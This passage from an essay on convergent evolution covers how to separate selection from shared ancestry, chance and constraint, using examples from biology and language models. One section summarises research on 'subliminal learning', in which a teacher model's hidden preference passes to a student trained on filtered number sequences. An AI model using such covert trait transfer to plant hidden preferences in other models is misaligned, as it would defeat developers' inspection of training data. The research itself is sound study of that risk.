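With three contrasts, this is far from significant (p = 0.4). Felsenstein's worst case had 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. A plot of all 40 points could look convincing even though almost all of the pattern came from the single split between the groups.

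The correction can still overstate the evidence when a single event changes both traits by a large amount. Raising both traits by 90 in C and D changes the third contrast to −24.5 and leaves the other two the same. The correlation rises to 0.997 (p = 0.003), even though the evidence for it is still one event. A random walk almost never produces a jump that large, so a method that assumes a random walk gives the jump enormous weight.

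In *The Unsolved Challenge to Phylogenetic Correlation Tests for Categorical Characters* (2015), Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn raised a similar objection to tests for traits that are either present or absent. A standard test, introduced by Mark Pagel in 1994, begins with a model in which each trait appears and disappears at its own rates. It then lets the rates for each trait depend on whether the other is present. If this improves the fit enough, the researcher concludes that the traits evolved together.

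All living mammals have hair and milk, and both traits appeared before living mammals branched apart. If each trait arose once, independently of the other, on a tree with 200 branches of equal length, the chance of both arising on the same branch would be 1 in 200. The test can therefore give a significant result from a single origin of each trait. But any two new traits from that branch would also pass, even if they were unrelated. The more than 6,000 species of mammal all inherited hair and milk from that branch, so they are not independent evidence that the traits are linked.

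### What each origin is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how much a miscount matters. Suppose a lineage in the right conditions evolves the feature with probability 0.5 if selection favours it and 0.1 otherwise. One origin then gives a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1, in favour of selection. Five independent origins give 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1. But if five species inherited the feature from one ancestor, and would have kept it whether or not selection favoured it, the ratio is still only 5 to 1.

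This assumes that all the lineages with an opportunity to evolve the feature did so. If k of n lineages evolved it, each failure also contributes a factor:

LR = (0.5/0.1)ᵏ × (0.5/0.9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With five origins in twenty opportunities, the ratio is 3,125 × 0.000148, or about 0.46 to 1. The same five origins now count slightly against selection, because on these figures we would expect about ten origins with selection and two without it. If one of the failures were instead a sixth origin, the ratio would rise ninefold to about 4.2 to 1, so the conclusion can depend on a single doubtful case.

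The record usually lacks failures. Speed and Arbuckle describe the literature as strongly biased towards demonstrations of convergence. They note that larger groups of species will contain more convergence by chance, and suggest reporting convergence per species or per million years. At a rate of 0.1 origins per lineage, fifty lineages would produce five origins on average without any selection for the feature.

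Researchers must also decide what counts as an opportunity. Squid could count as a failure to evolve the shark's shape, or as never having had the opportunity because they lack a backbone. Leaving them out is reasonable if the claim concerns only vertebrates, but researchers should decide this before they see how it affects the ratio.

### Parallel evolution

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the origins have no common cause apart from selection. In *parallel evolution*, separate lineages evolve the same feature by reusing machinery they all inherited. Three-spined sticklebacks from the sea colonised many lakes after the last ice age, and several lake populations have since lost their pelvic spines. In some of them, the loss involved the same stretch of DNA, which switches on the gene *Pitx1* in the pelvis. The losses were separate events, but these populations had all inherited DNA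 that could change in the same way to produce them.

Shared machinery can make a feature likely to arise even without selection for it, and often nobody knows whether it does. Suppose there is one chance in five that the machinery raises the probability of the feature without selection from 0.1 to 0.5. Then

P(five origins | no selection) = 0.2 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00626

With selection, the probability is 0.5⁵, or 0.03125. The ratio falls from 3,125 to 1 to roughly 5 to 1, the same as for a single origin. Even a hundred origins with the same machinery could not raise the ratio above 1/0.2, or 5, because the same unresolved doubt applies to all of them. Raising it further would require lineages without the machinery, or direct study of the machinery itself.

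In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from convergence that evolution keeps arriving at the same designs because few designs work well, and that something like humans was close to inevitable. Stephen Jay Gould had drawn the opposite conclusion from the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada, which Conway Morris also studied. He thought that chance events had shaped life so strongly that a rerun of its history would produce very different forms.

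The philosopher Russell Powell objects that Conway Morris fails to separate convergence from parallelism. Cases of parallelism may reflect only how related lineages tend to evolve given their common inheritance, so they cannot show that the same designs would appear in a history where that inheritance never evolved.

Powell argues that two eyes can be convergent even if the same gene starts both, because convergence depends on whether lineages share the machinery that directly produces the feature. This is a response to the objection that all animals share some genes, so parallelism differs from convergence only in degree. The gene *Pax-6*, for example, helps to start eye development in both vertebrates and insects, and switching it on in the wrong part of an insect can produce an extra eye there. But *Pax-6* only sets off a long chain of events, and later steps determine what kind of eye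 develops. Once we know those steps, we learn nothing more about the result from *Pax-6*. Philosophers say that the nearer cause "screens off" the more distant one.

Powell has the stronger argument about inevitability, but parallel cases can still be good evidence of selection. Sticklebacks in the sea also have *Pitx1* and have generally kept their spines, so the inherited machinery alone can't explain why the spines disappeared in lakes. Something about lakes must have made a difference. The stickleback case doesn't show what would happen to an animal with a different pelvis.

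### Family trees of language models

Language models combine all these problems. A developer may start from another model's weights, and most developers use similar architectures, published methods and overlapping training text. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models (*distillation*), which is the kind of sideways copying that worried Galton. Like lake sticklebacks, networks trained from different random weights have separate origins but are not fully independent if they share data and architecture.

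Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to reconstruct the family tree with methods from population genetics. They cut short lines of mathematical text or computer code, gave each model 128 of these fragments, and sampled 32 continuations of each. Models divide text into pieces differently, so Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of the continuations. Their similarity score for two models is

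S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Here P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of fragment g that begin with a, P₂ is the same for model 2, and each sum covers all fragments and continuations. In the genetic analogy, fragments correspond to genes and continuations to gene variants. A standard algorithm then arranges the models into a tree, using −log S as the distance between each pair.

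Yax and colleagues checked the method on five models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. It recovered the true tree exactly with the mathematical fragments, but misplaced the root with the code fragments, though the branching was right. They then applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and most fell into their known families.

The exceptions are more interesting for counting origins. The tree mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which came from different organisations. All three had been trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the tree showed shared training data as if it were shared ancestry. If two unrelated models converged on the same outputs independently, this method would also place them close together, much as a tree with the fewest changes hides convergence among salamanders.

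Ability probably affects the distances as well. Yax and colleagues used the distances to predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, and the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average. The tree also puts every model at the tip of a branch, although some, such as Mistral 7B, are ancestors of others. It cannot show that a model took its weights from one family and its training examples from another.

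A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when nobody can see the trait in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any reply containing anything but numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. When they asked for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

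The effect is real but unreliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but much less consistently in open ones. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 98% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only about 1% with another system prompt.

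The training method also affects transfer. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can use to change each table of weights. Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank and found that transfer weakened as rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights in training. Training all the weights could also pass on the preference when they used far more sequences.

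Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between different base models. A preference can also cross between models through ordinary written answers, but people and language models can often spot traces of it in the text. Subliminal transfer therefore looks a little like parallel evolution, in that it works best between systems with a common ancestor.

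So if two models share a base, the absence of the trait from their training data does not show that they are independent. For models from separate bases, subliminal transfer is probably a minor concern. The trait can pass between them much more easily through text that plainly shows it.

### Shared mistakes and shared answers

Accurate models will agree on correct answers regardless of their history, so shared mistakes are better evidence of dependence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

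| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

These averages don't measure how dependent the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two independent models that both miss it would then choose the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.6, which is the Helm average.

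Differences in agreement between pairs of models are more useful, since a plausible wrong answer should affect models from every company. On HuggingFace, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on mistakes was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for these factors and for size. This could be convergence, or the best models may share more data and methods than their companies disclose.

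Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, look closely related. They gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Counting them as two origins because they have different names and owners would probably mean counting one model twice.

Other tests show similar clustering. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 difficult questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The real share varied from about that level up to 100%. (When 37 models agree on a wrong answer, it is also worth checking the answer key.)

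In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but independent mistakes would have cancelled out much more.

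Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of observations. If n systems have errors with the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, cites a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1/0.77, or 1.3. That is too pessimistic, because some events surprise everybody and give even unrelated forecasters the same error. But Spiro adds that the models were wrong about much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed. Human writing is therefore a likely common source.

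Models give similar responses even to open-ended requests, where a tempting wrong answer can't explain the similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if each had its own distinct style of answer.

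Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will be alike in topic and format whoever writes them. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The excess is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so a count of eight is closer to what distinct styles would produce than to what complete mixing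 would.

Requests for a metaphor about time show how hard it is to explain why models give similar answers. Of the original models' answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, 90% used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither group had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. But this does not make each model a separate origin. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention shared data and text from other models as possibilities. Both are forms of Galton's problem.

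### Fourteen inventions

The design of AI models has its own selection process, in which researchers propose components and keep those that do well on benchmarks. Spiro lists 14 design traits that, by his count, different research groups invented independently three to five times. Attention, which gives some parts of an input more weight than others, has five inventions on the list. Four more traits also have five:

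- normalisation, which keeps a network's internal activity within a steady range
- gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through
- positional encoding, which marks where each item stands in a sequence
- contrastive self-supervised learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from mismatched ones

Spiro then tried a stricter rule that counted inventions separately only if they came from different areas of application and shared no authors. The counts for attention, normalisation and gating each fell from five to four. But researchers read papers by strangers in other fields, so this rule cannot establish independence either. Spiro acknowledges this and says the counts should be treated as upper bounds.

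Normalisation shows how far below the upper bound the true number may be. The four origins left under the stricter rule are in image recognition, language, image style and object detection. These match the original uses of batch, layer, instance and group normalisation, respectively. Batch normalisation appeared in 2015, and the papers that introduced the other three presented them as modifications of or alternatives to it. If Spiro had these methods in mind, the four origins are one invention and three descendants. With the probabilities used earlier, five origins support selection by 3,125 to 1, four by 625 to 1, and one by 5 to 1.

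The list also includes only traits invented at least three times, and Spiro does not count the groups that faced the same problem and solved it another way. It is also unclear what should count as a lineage. Spiro calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, counting some 20 major research groups as lineages in AI and millions of species as lineages in biology. One million divided by 20 is 50,000, so the figure may reflect little more than the choice to compare research groups with species.

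## Telling selection from chance, constraint and by-products

Biologists usually want more evidence of selection than repetition alone, because chance or a shared constraint can make a feature originate independently many times. They look for a feature that keeps appearing in the same kind of environment, a pattern that chance and constraint would not normally produce.

Losos lists three ways that even that match can mislead. The match may be a coincidence. The feature may be a by-product of selection on another feature, which biologists call a *correlated response*. Or the feature may be an *exaptation*, meaning that it evolved earlier for some other reason and only later proved useful in that environment.

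### The rival explanations

The standard model of random change is *Brownian motion*, the random walk that Felsenstein's method assumes. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated this process on randomly generated family trees and compared the results with measurements of real lizard skulls, which included a known case of convergence among plant-eaters. Random evolution could produce as much convergence as the skulls showed.

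In *New methods for measuring convergence with quantitative data*, Stayton counted two distantly related species as convergent if their measurements were closer to each other's than to those of their own close relatives. By this standard, random evolution sometimes produced nearly as much convergence as was theoretically possible. Convergence was greatest on evenly branching trees with many species, and when there were few traits.

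A simpler case shows why the number of traits matters so much. Take two ancestors that differ by some distance, and suppose that drift changes the difference between their descendants, in each trait, by a random amount whose standard deviation equals that distance. The probability that the descendants end up closer together than their ancestors were is:

| Traits measured | Probability |
|---|---|
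| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

When two species are compared on one trait, a random change is about as likely to narrow the gap between them as to widen it, but with ten traits almost every change widens it. However, surveys compare many species, and 32 species make 496 pairs. If every pair were like the one above, we would expect drift to make about 12 of them converge on five traits.

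Drift is thus a serious alternative to selection when two species have similar leg lengths, but a poor explanation for the torpedo shape, where many traits match at once. Stayton also found that some real data sets had significantly more convergence than the simulations, especially data sets that included species whose ranges do not overlap. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) concludes that, without null models, long lists of convergent features do not show that any particular process is common.

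Constraint makes chance matches between systems more likely by reducing the number of possible outcomes. In DNA, for example, each position holds one of only four letters. If two lineages start with the same letter and each replaces it once at random, they will end up with the same new letter a third of the time.

Development can also limit the forms that bodies take. Losos writes that salamander species that lost a toe had fewer cells in their limb buds because their bodies had become smaller or their cells larger. Pere Alberch and Emily Gale tested this link in 1985 by treating the limb buds of salamanders and frogs with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The salamanders tended to lose the fifth toe and the frogs the first. In each group, this is the last toe to form and the one usually missing in wild species that have lost a toe.

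Nobody in that laboratory was selecting for four toes, so development can explain which toe disappears, but not why the limb buds of wild salamanders came to have fewer cells. Selection for a smaller body may well have caused that reduction, in which case the missing toe would be a correlated response.

Losos gives a similar example. Suppose a habitat favours small animals, and several species become small by keeping juvenile features as adults. They may all end up with webbed feet as well. Selection for small size would then have caused webbed feet to correlate with the habitat, and it would be wrong to conclude that webbed feet are useful there. This mistake is most likely in parallel evolution, because lineages that use the same developmental pathway probably also share the correlations that come with it.

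Exaptation is different because the feature is useful where we find it. Lizards that live on rock faces tend to have flat heads, presumably because a flat head fits into crevices and helps on broad vertical surfaces. The Cuban lizard *Anolis bartschi* fits this pattern. But most of its relatives live in trees and have flat heads too, so its ancestors already had flat heads when they moved to rock. In other groups of lizards, the head became flatter with the move to rock.

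Revell, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *A Phylogenetic Test for Adaptive Convergence in Rock-Dwelling Lizards*, examined four groups and found both histories behind the shared head shape. Species that moved onto rock also generally evolved longer legs than their close relatives, but the groups' legs differed so much to begin with that rock-dwellers as a whole did not have longer legs than other lizards. A study therefore needs to count changes on the tree to detect the change in the legs, and to compare living species to detect the flat head of *A. bartschi*.

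### Spandrels

Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of ignoring most of these alternatives. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, opens with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches. This design automatically leaves a tapering triangular space between neighbouring arches, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect had designed the building around them.

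Gould and Lewontin objected mostly to adaptationists' method. As they describe it, an adaptationist divides an animal into parts and explains each part as a good solution to some problem. If an explanation fails, the adaptationist proposes another of the same kind and accepts it if it sounds plausible. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs for something, but finding that use would not explain why they were tiny, because they might have shrunk as a by-product of changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

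In terms of the likelihood ratio, the accusation is that biologists estimated P(O | S), the probability of the feature given selection, but never estimated P(O | N), its probability if it was not selected for.

The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983, in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* He accepted that many adaptive stories were careless. But he argued that nobody can prove directly that a feature arose by chance, so researchers should first try to find a selective explanation and fall back on chance when they fail. He added that looking for the function of organs had been enormously productive in physiology, which is true. (William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood partly by wondering what the valves in veins were for.)

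In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the architectural analogy. He pointed out that builders have several ways to support a dome above a square space, and that the smooth surfaces in St Mark's are particularly good for mosaics. Something has to fill the corners, but it did not have to be those surfaces. Likewise, even if an animal's body must have some part in a certain place, selection may still have shaped that part.

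Mayr's rule is useful for discovering functions but not for estimating how often selection is responsible. There is nearly always another adaptive story to try, so a researcher who follows the rule will hardly ever get to the alternatives. Simulations like Stayton's can also predict what chance would produce, so chance no longer has to be just the explanation left over when adaptive ones fail.

In 1993, Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed calling a feature an adaptation if it gives the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a specified environment, regardless of its history. This definition makes claims of adaptation much easier to test, but it does not help with inferring what a system was selected for, because that is a question about the past.

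### What each test can exclude

The most common test is for an association between feature and environment, corrected for relatedness with methods like those used to count origins. If a feature arose only from drift, or only from a constraint that all the lineages share, it should be about as likely to evolve in one environment as in another. A strong association therefore counts against both explanations.

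Some coincidences will still pass a statistical test. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests twenty unrelated pairs of features and environments has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Losos mentions biologists who reject the statistical approach for this reason, and answers that every other science accepts the same risk. Correlated responses and exaptations are a bigger limitation because they produce real associations, so no amount of this kind of data will reveal them.

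The test can also miss selection that did occur. Burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, hind legs or teeth, depending on the species, so living underground is not consistently associated with any one of these tools. Large canine teeth probably evolved for catching prey in some mammals and for defence in others, which weakens their association with either function.

Another approach is to fit models of how the trait changed. Brownian motion for a trait X is

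dX = σ dW

where dW is a random step and σ sets its typical size. The *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process* adds a pull towards an optimum θ:

dX = α(θ − X) dt + σ dW

The further X is from θ, the stronger the pull, and α sets its strength. On average, half of the distance to the optimum disappears in a time of ln 2/α. Under Brownian motion, the variance of X grows as σ²t without limit. With the pull, it is

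Var(X) = (σ²/2α)(1 − e^(−2αt))

which levels off at σ²/2α. Lineages that drift keep spreading out, while lineages with the same optimum gather round it and stay there.

Suppose two ancestors have trait values of 0 and 10, and their lineages evolve separately for 10 million years with a drift rate σ² of 1 per million years. If the trait only drifts, the probability that the two descendants end up within 1 unit of each other is about 1.5%. If both lineages are also pulled towards an optimum of 5 with strength α = 0.5 per million years, the probability is about 52%. Finding them that close would therefore favour the shared optimum over drift by about 34 to 1.

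The ratio is this large partly because the example specifies the optimum in advance. In practice, researchers estimate the optima from the same data. The program SURFACE adds optima to branches of a tree as long as the fit improves by more than a penalty for complexity, then merges optima wherever this doesn't worsen the score. Lineages that end up with the same optimum count as convergent. Speed and Arbuckle note that, unlike most measures of convergence, this one assumes that adaptation is the cause. To check the result, researchers have to run the program on data simulated without shared optima and see how much false convergence it reports.

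If an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model fits much better than Brownian motion, that is evidence against unlimited drift but little else. Divergence by drift will also level off if development keeps a trait within certain limits. A by-product can fit the model too. If foot webbing is always a fixed multiple of some juvenile trait, and selection pulls the juvenile trait towards an optimum, the webbing also follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with the same α and its own optimum. Natalie Cooper and colleagues warned in 2016 that small data sets and slight measurement error can also make the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model look better than it is.

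To separate a selected feature from its companions, one needs to know what each of them does for the animal. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a method for this in 1983. Measure several traits in many individuals, record how well each individual survives or reproduces, and fit

w = c + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error

Here w is an individual's fitness relative to the average, z₁ and z₂ are its traits, c is a constant, and each β is the effect of one trait on w with the others held fixed. This regression would have shown that Sober's toy did not select balls for being black, provided that a few of the black balls were large.

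A trait can increase under selection even when selection acts directly against it, as happened in one of Darwin's finches. In 1977 a drought killed most of the medium ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, and the survivors had wider beaks on average than the birds that died. But Trevor Price, Peter Grant and colleagues reported in 1984 that selection had directly favoured narrower beaks. Large birds with deep beaks could crack the hard seeds that remained, and these birds also tend to have wide beaks. Suppose beak depth has a direct effect on fitness of 0.6, width has a direct effect of −0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.8, all in standard units. Average width then increases by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28.

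The regression can control only for measured traits. If the real cause is an unmeasured trait, its effect will appear in the coefficient of whichever measured trait correlates with it most closely.

Experiments on performance can help because they show how a trait could make a difference. Longer legs let lizards run faster, and Losos gives wings and leaves as other cases in which researchers have confirmed the expected effect. But a capability is useful only if the animal needs it, which researchers have to check by observing animals in the wild. *Anolis* lizards rarely jump as far as they can, so a longer maximum jump would probably do little for them.

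None of this excludes exaptation. A flat head may help *A. bartschi* survive on rock today, and a regression would show that benefit, even though the head did not evolve there. Testing a feature's origin requires putting animals without it into the conditions in which it supposedly evolved.

John Endler noticed that guppies in Trinidad were more colourful in stretches of stream without dangerous predators, so he moved some from a pool with predators to one without. Their descendants became more colourful within about two years. Endler knew what the founders looked like, so he could rule out exaptation as the explanation.

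One transplant cannot rule out a correlated response. Life without predators may have favoured some other change, such as slower growth, and colour may have changed with it. Endler's experiments in artificial ponds make this much less likely. He lined the ponds with coarse or fine gravel and kept the guppies with or without a dangerous predator. The guppies' spots evolved towards the size of the gravel when the predator was present, which would make the fish harder to see, and away from that size when it was absent. It is hard to think of a by-product of growth that would depend on both the gravel and the predator in this way.

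Few features evolve fast enough for anyone to repeat Endler's experiment, and the experimenter has to know which conditions to re-create. A family tree is of limited help in working out those conditions. Losos concedes to critics of the method that animals do not inherit their surroundings. For example, every species in a group may face a certain predator today even though their common ancestor never met it. He adds that diet and choice of habitat depend partly on the animal's own behaviour, which descendants can inherit.

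### Echolocation in bats and dolphins

Bats and toothed whales evolved echolocation separately, but some of their proteins changed in the same ways. The best-known changes are in prestin, a protein that helps the ear pick up high-pitched sound. Losos reports 14 identical changes to its amino acids (the units of a protein) in whales and bats, and thinks they are almost surely adaptations for echolocation. He also thinks constraint played a role, because both groups started from the same mammalian ear.

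Joe Parker and colleagues then searched for the same thing across the genome. In *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals* (2013), they analysed 2,326 genes in 22 mammals. For each gene, they compared how well the sequences fitted the accepted family tree with how well they fitted a false tree that put echolocating species together. If the same changes have evolved in a gene in bats and dolphins, the false tree fits that gene better than it otherwise would. They reported signs of convergence in nearly 200 genes, including many involved in hearing and, more surprisingly, some involved in vision.

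The study lacked a good estimate of how many such genes two mammals with nothing special in common would share. Two groups supplied one in 2015. Gregg Thomas and Matthew Hahn compared bats with the cow, which is related to the dolphin and does not echolocate. Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang also compared echolocating lineages with similar lineages that do not echolocate. Both groups found about as much convergence where echolocation could not explain it. Zou and Zhang found the same even among the hearing proteins that had seemed most convincing.

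So the genes would have converged anyway. With thousands of proteins, hundreds of positions in each and only 20 amino acids, many coincidences are normal. Many positions also tolerate only a few amino acids, which makes coincidences even more common. The comparison with the cow controls for both, since the cow's proteins have the same length and much the same limits as the dolphin's.

I think this settles the genome-wide claim, but not whether the convergence in any particular gene is adaptive. A few real adaptations would hardly show in a total made up mostly of coincidences. Similarly, Mendes et al. (2016) note that earlier studies had shown molecular convergence often accompanies convergent features, but not how often it is adaptive.

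Fukushima and Pollock (2023), in *Detecting macroevolutionary genotype–phenotype associations using error-corrected rates of protein convergence*, present a method for examining genes one at a time. They worry mainly about errors in the family tree. If the tree separates two lineages that belong together, every change they inherited from a common ancestor looks like two independent changes.

The correction uses the fact that DNA specifies an amino acid with three letters, and that several triplets specify the same one. Some changes to the DNA therefore alter the protein, while others are silent. Selection has little effect on silent changes, but a wrong tree creates false convergence in both. Fukushima and Pollock calculate

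ω_C = (O_N / E_N) / (O_S / E_S)

where O is the observed number of convergent changes and E the number expected without selection, for changes that alter the protein (N) and silent ones (S). If an error in the tree triples both kinds, the threes cancel and ω_C stays at 1. If selection triples only the changes that alter the protein, ω_C rises to 3.

Fukushima and Pollock tested ω_C on simulated genes 500 triplets long, in a tree of 32 species. In one set of simulations, selection favoured the same amino acids at 25 positions in two distant lineages, which produced about four extra convergent changes. ω_C and two older measures each detected the convergence in 70–80% of these simulations. When they copied a gene from one lineage to the other, or scrambled the tree, the older measures falsely indicated convergence, while ω_C stayed near 1.

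When the method was applied to real genes, prestin passed. Its ω_C was high for the echolocating bats and whales and lower for their closest relatives in the data, which served as a control much like the cow. This control is still necessary because correcting for errors in the tree does not automatically correct for constraint. Silent changes cannot be used to tell how few amino acids a position tolerates.

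Fukushima and Pollock then examined more than 20 million pairs of branches in 21 vertebrate genomes. If 5% of pairs without selection exceeded a threshold by chance, there would be about a million false alarms. They present the results as hypotheses, which seems right.

Scans of populations within a species have the same problem. Researchers take several pairs of populations that have adapted to different environments, find the most divergent parts of the genome in each pair, and look for parts that recur across pairs. If they take the top 5% from each of two pairs, chance alone would put 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of the genome, on both lists. Fraser and Whiting (2019), in *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*, examined 34 studies and found, on average, about seven times as much overlap as expected by chance.

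The multiplication assumes that false alarms fall in random places, and Fraser and Whiting warn that they may not, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. For instance, stretches of DNA that are seldom reshuffled between generations can diverge quickly in every pair, whether or not they contain anything useful. The excess also depended on study design. Typical overlap was about 9.5 times the chance level in studies that sampled many populations along a gradient, and about 2.6 times in studies of simple pairs.

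A null model can also be too accommodating. *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* treats each family of genes as either under selection or not, with fixed probabilities of switching between the two states. In the long run a proportion

S = P_gain / (P_gain + P_loss)

will be under selection in any species, and two species will overlap by chance in S² of the families. The model uses S = 0.201, which gives an overlap of about 4%. But that value comes from the overlap actually observed between the most distant species, on the assumption that all of it is chance. A null model set up like this can be compared with how fast the overlap declines. It cannot show whether the last 4% is chance, because it took that for granted.

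### Networks before training

To infer what training selected for in a neural network, researchers can compare it with an untrained network that has the same architecture and can process the same inputs but has random weights. If the untrained network already shows a feature, the training objective was not needed to produce it. Biologists cannot make the equivalent comparison because every animal is a product of evolution.

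A layer with random weights can largely preserve the similarities among its inputs. If each unit adds up the pixels of a photograph with independent random weights, the distance between two photographs in the layer will be nearly proportional to the distance between their pixels. For m units, the squared distance is typically off by a fraction of about √(2/m), or 4% for 1,000 units. Two such layers will therefore largely agree on which photographs are alike, even with no weights in common.

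The shuffled baseline that Gröger and colleagues used does not remove the agreement that comes from processing the same inputs. Scoring an untrained network measures that agreement and often gives a higher baseline.

Untrained networks can also have features that look much more like products of learning. Seungdae Baek and colleagues reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that some units in an image network with random weights responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Architecture and chance differences between units can apparently produce rough face selectivity without any training. The similarity between face-selective units in a trained network and face-selective cells in monkeys' brains may therefore not be a case of convergence under selection for recognising faces.

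Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that language models with random weights could predict people's brain responses to sentences surprisingly well, though not as well as trained models. One possible explanation was that the architecture itself made the models process language somewhat as brains do, which would be a constraint in the sense used here.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues gave a simpler explanation for why untrained models can predict brain responses. In the data they re-examined, these models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and the position of words within the text could predict. Brain responses vary with both, and even a random network carries information about them. Together with fixed representations of individual words, these properties also accounted for much of what the trained models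 predicted. Working out why an untrained baseline is not zero may therefore show that the score was measuring something other than what was intended.

The most direct challenge to features found inside language models came from work on *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the internal activity x of a larger one as a combination of a few items from a long list:

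f = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Bf + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and f records how active each item on the list is. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to something recognisable, such as references to rivers. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe an item from examples of text that activate it, then test how well the description predicts which other text will activate it.

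In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the whole procedure to Pythia models with randomised weights and report that the items often received scores similar to those from the trained models. Each word enters a model as its own list of numbers, and random layers tend to keep different words distinguishable. An autoencoder can therefore find an item that responds to the word "river", and a description of that item will predict its activity very well, even though the randomised model could not have learned anything about rivers.

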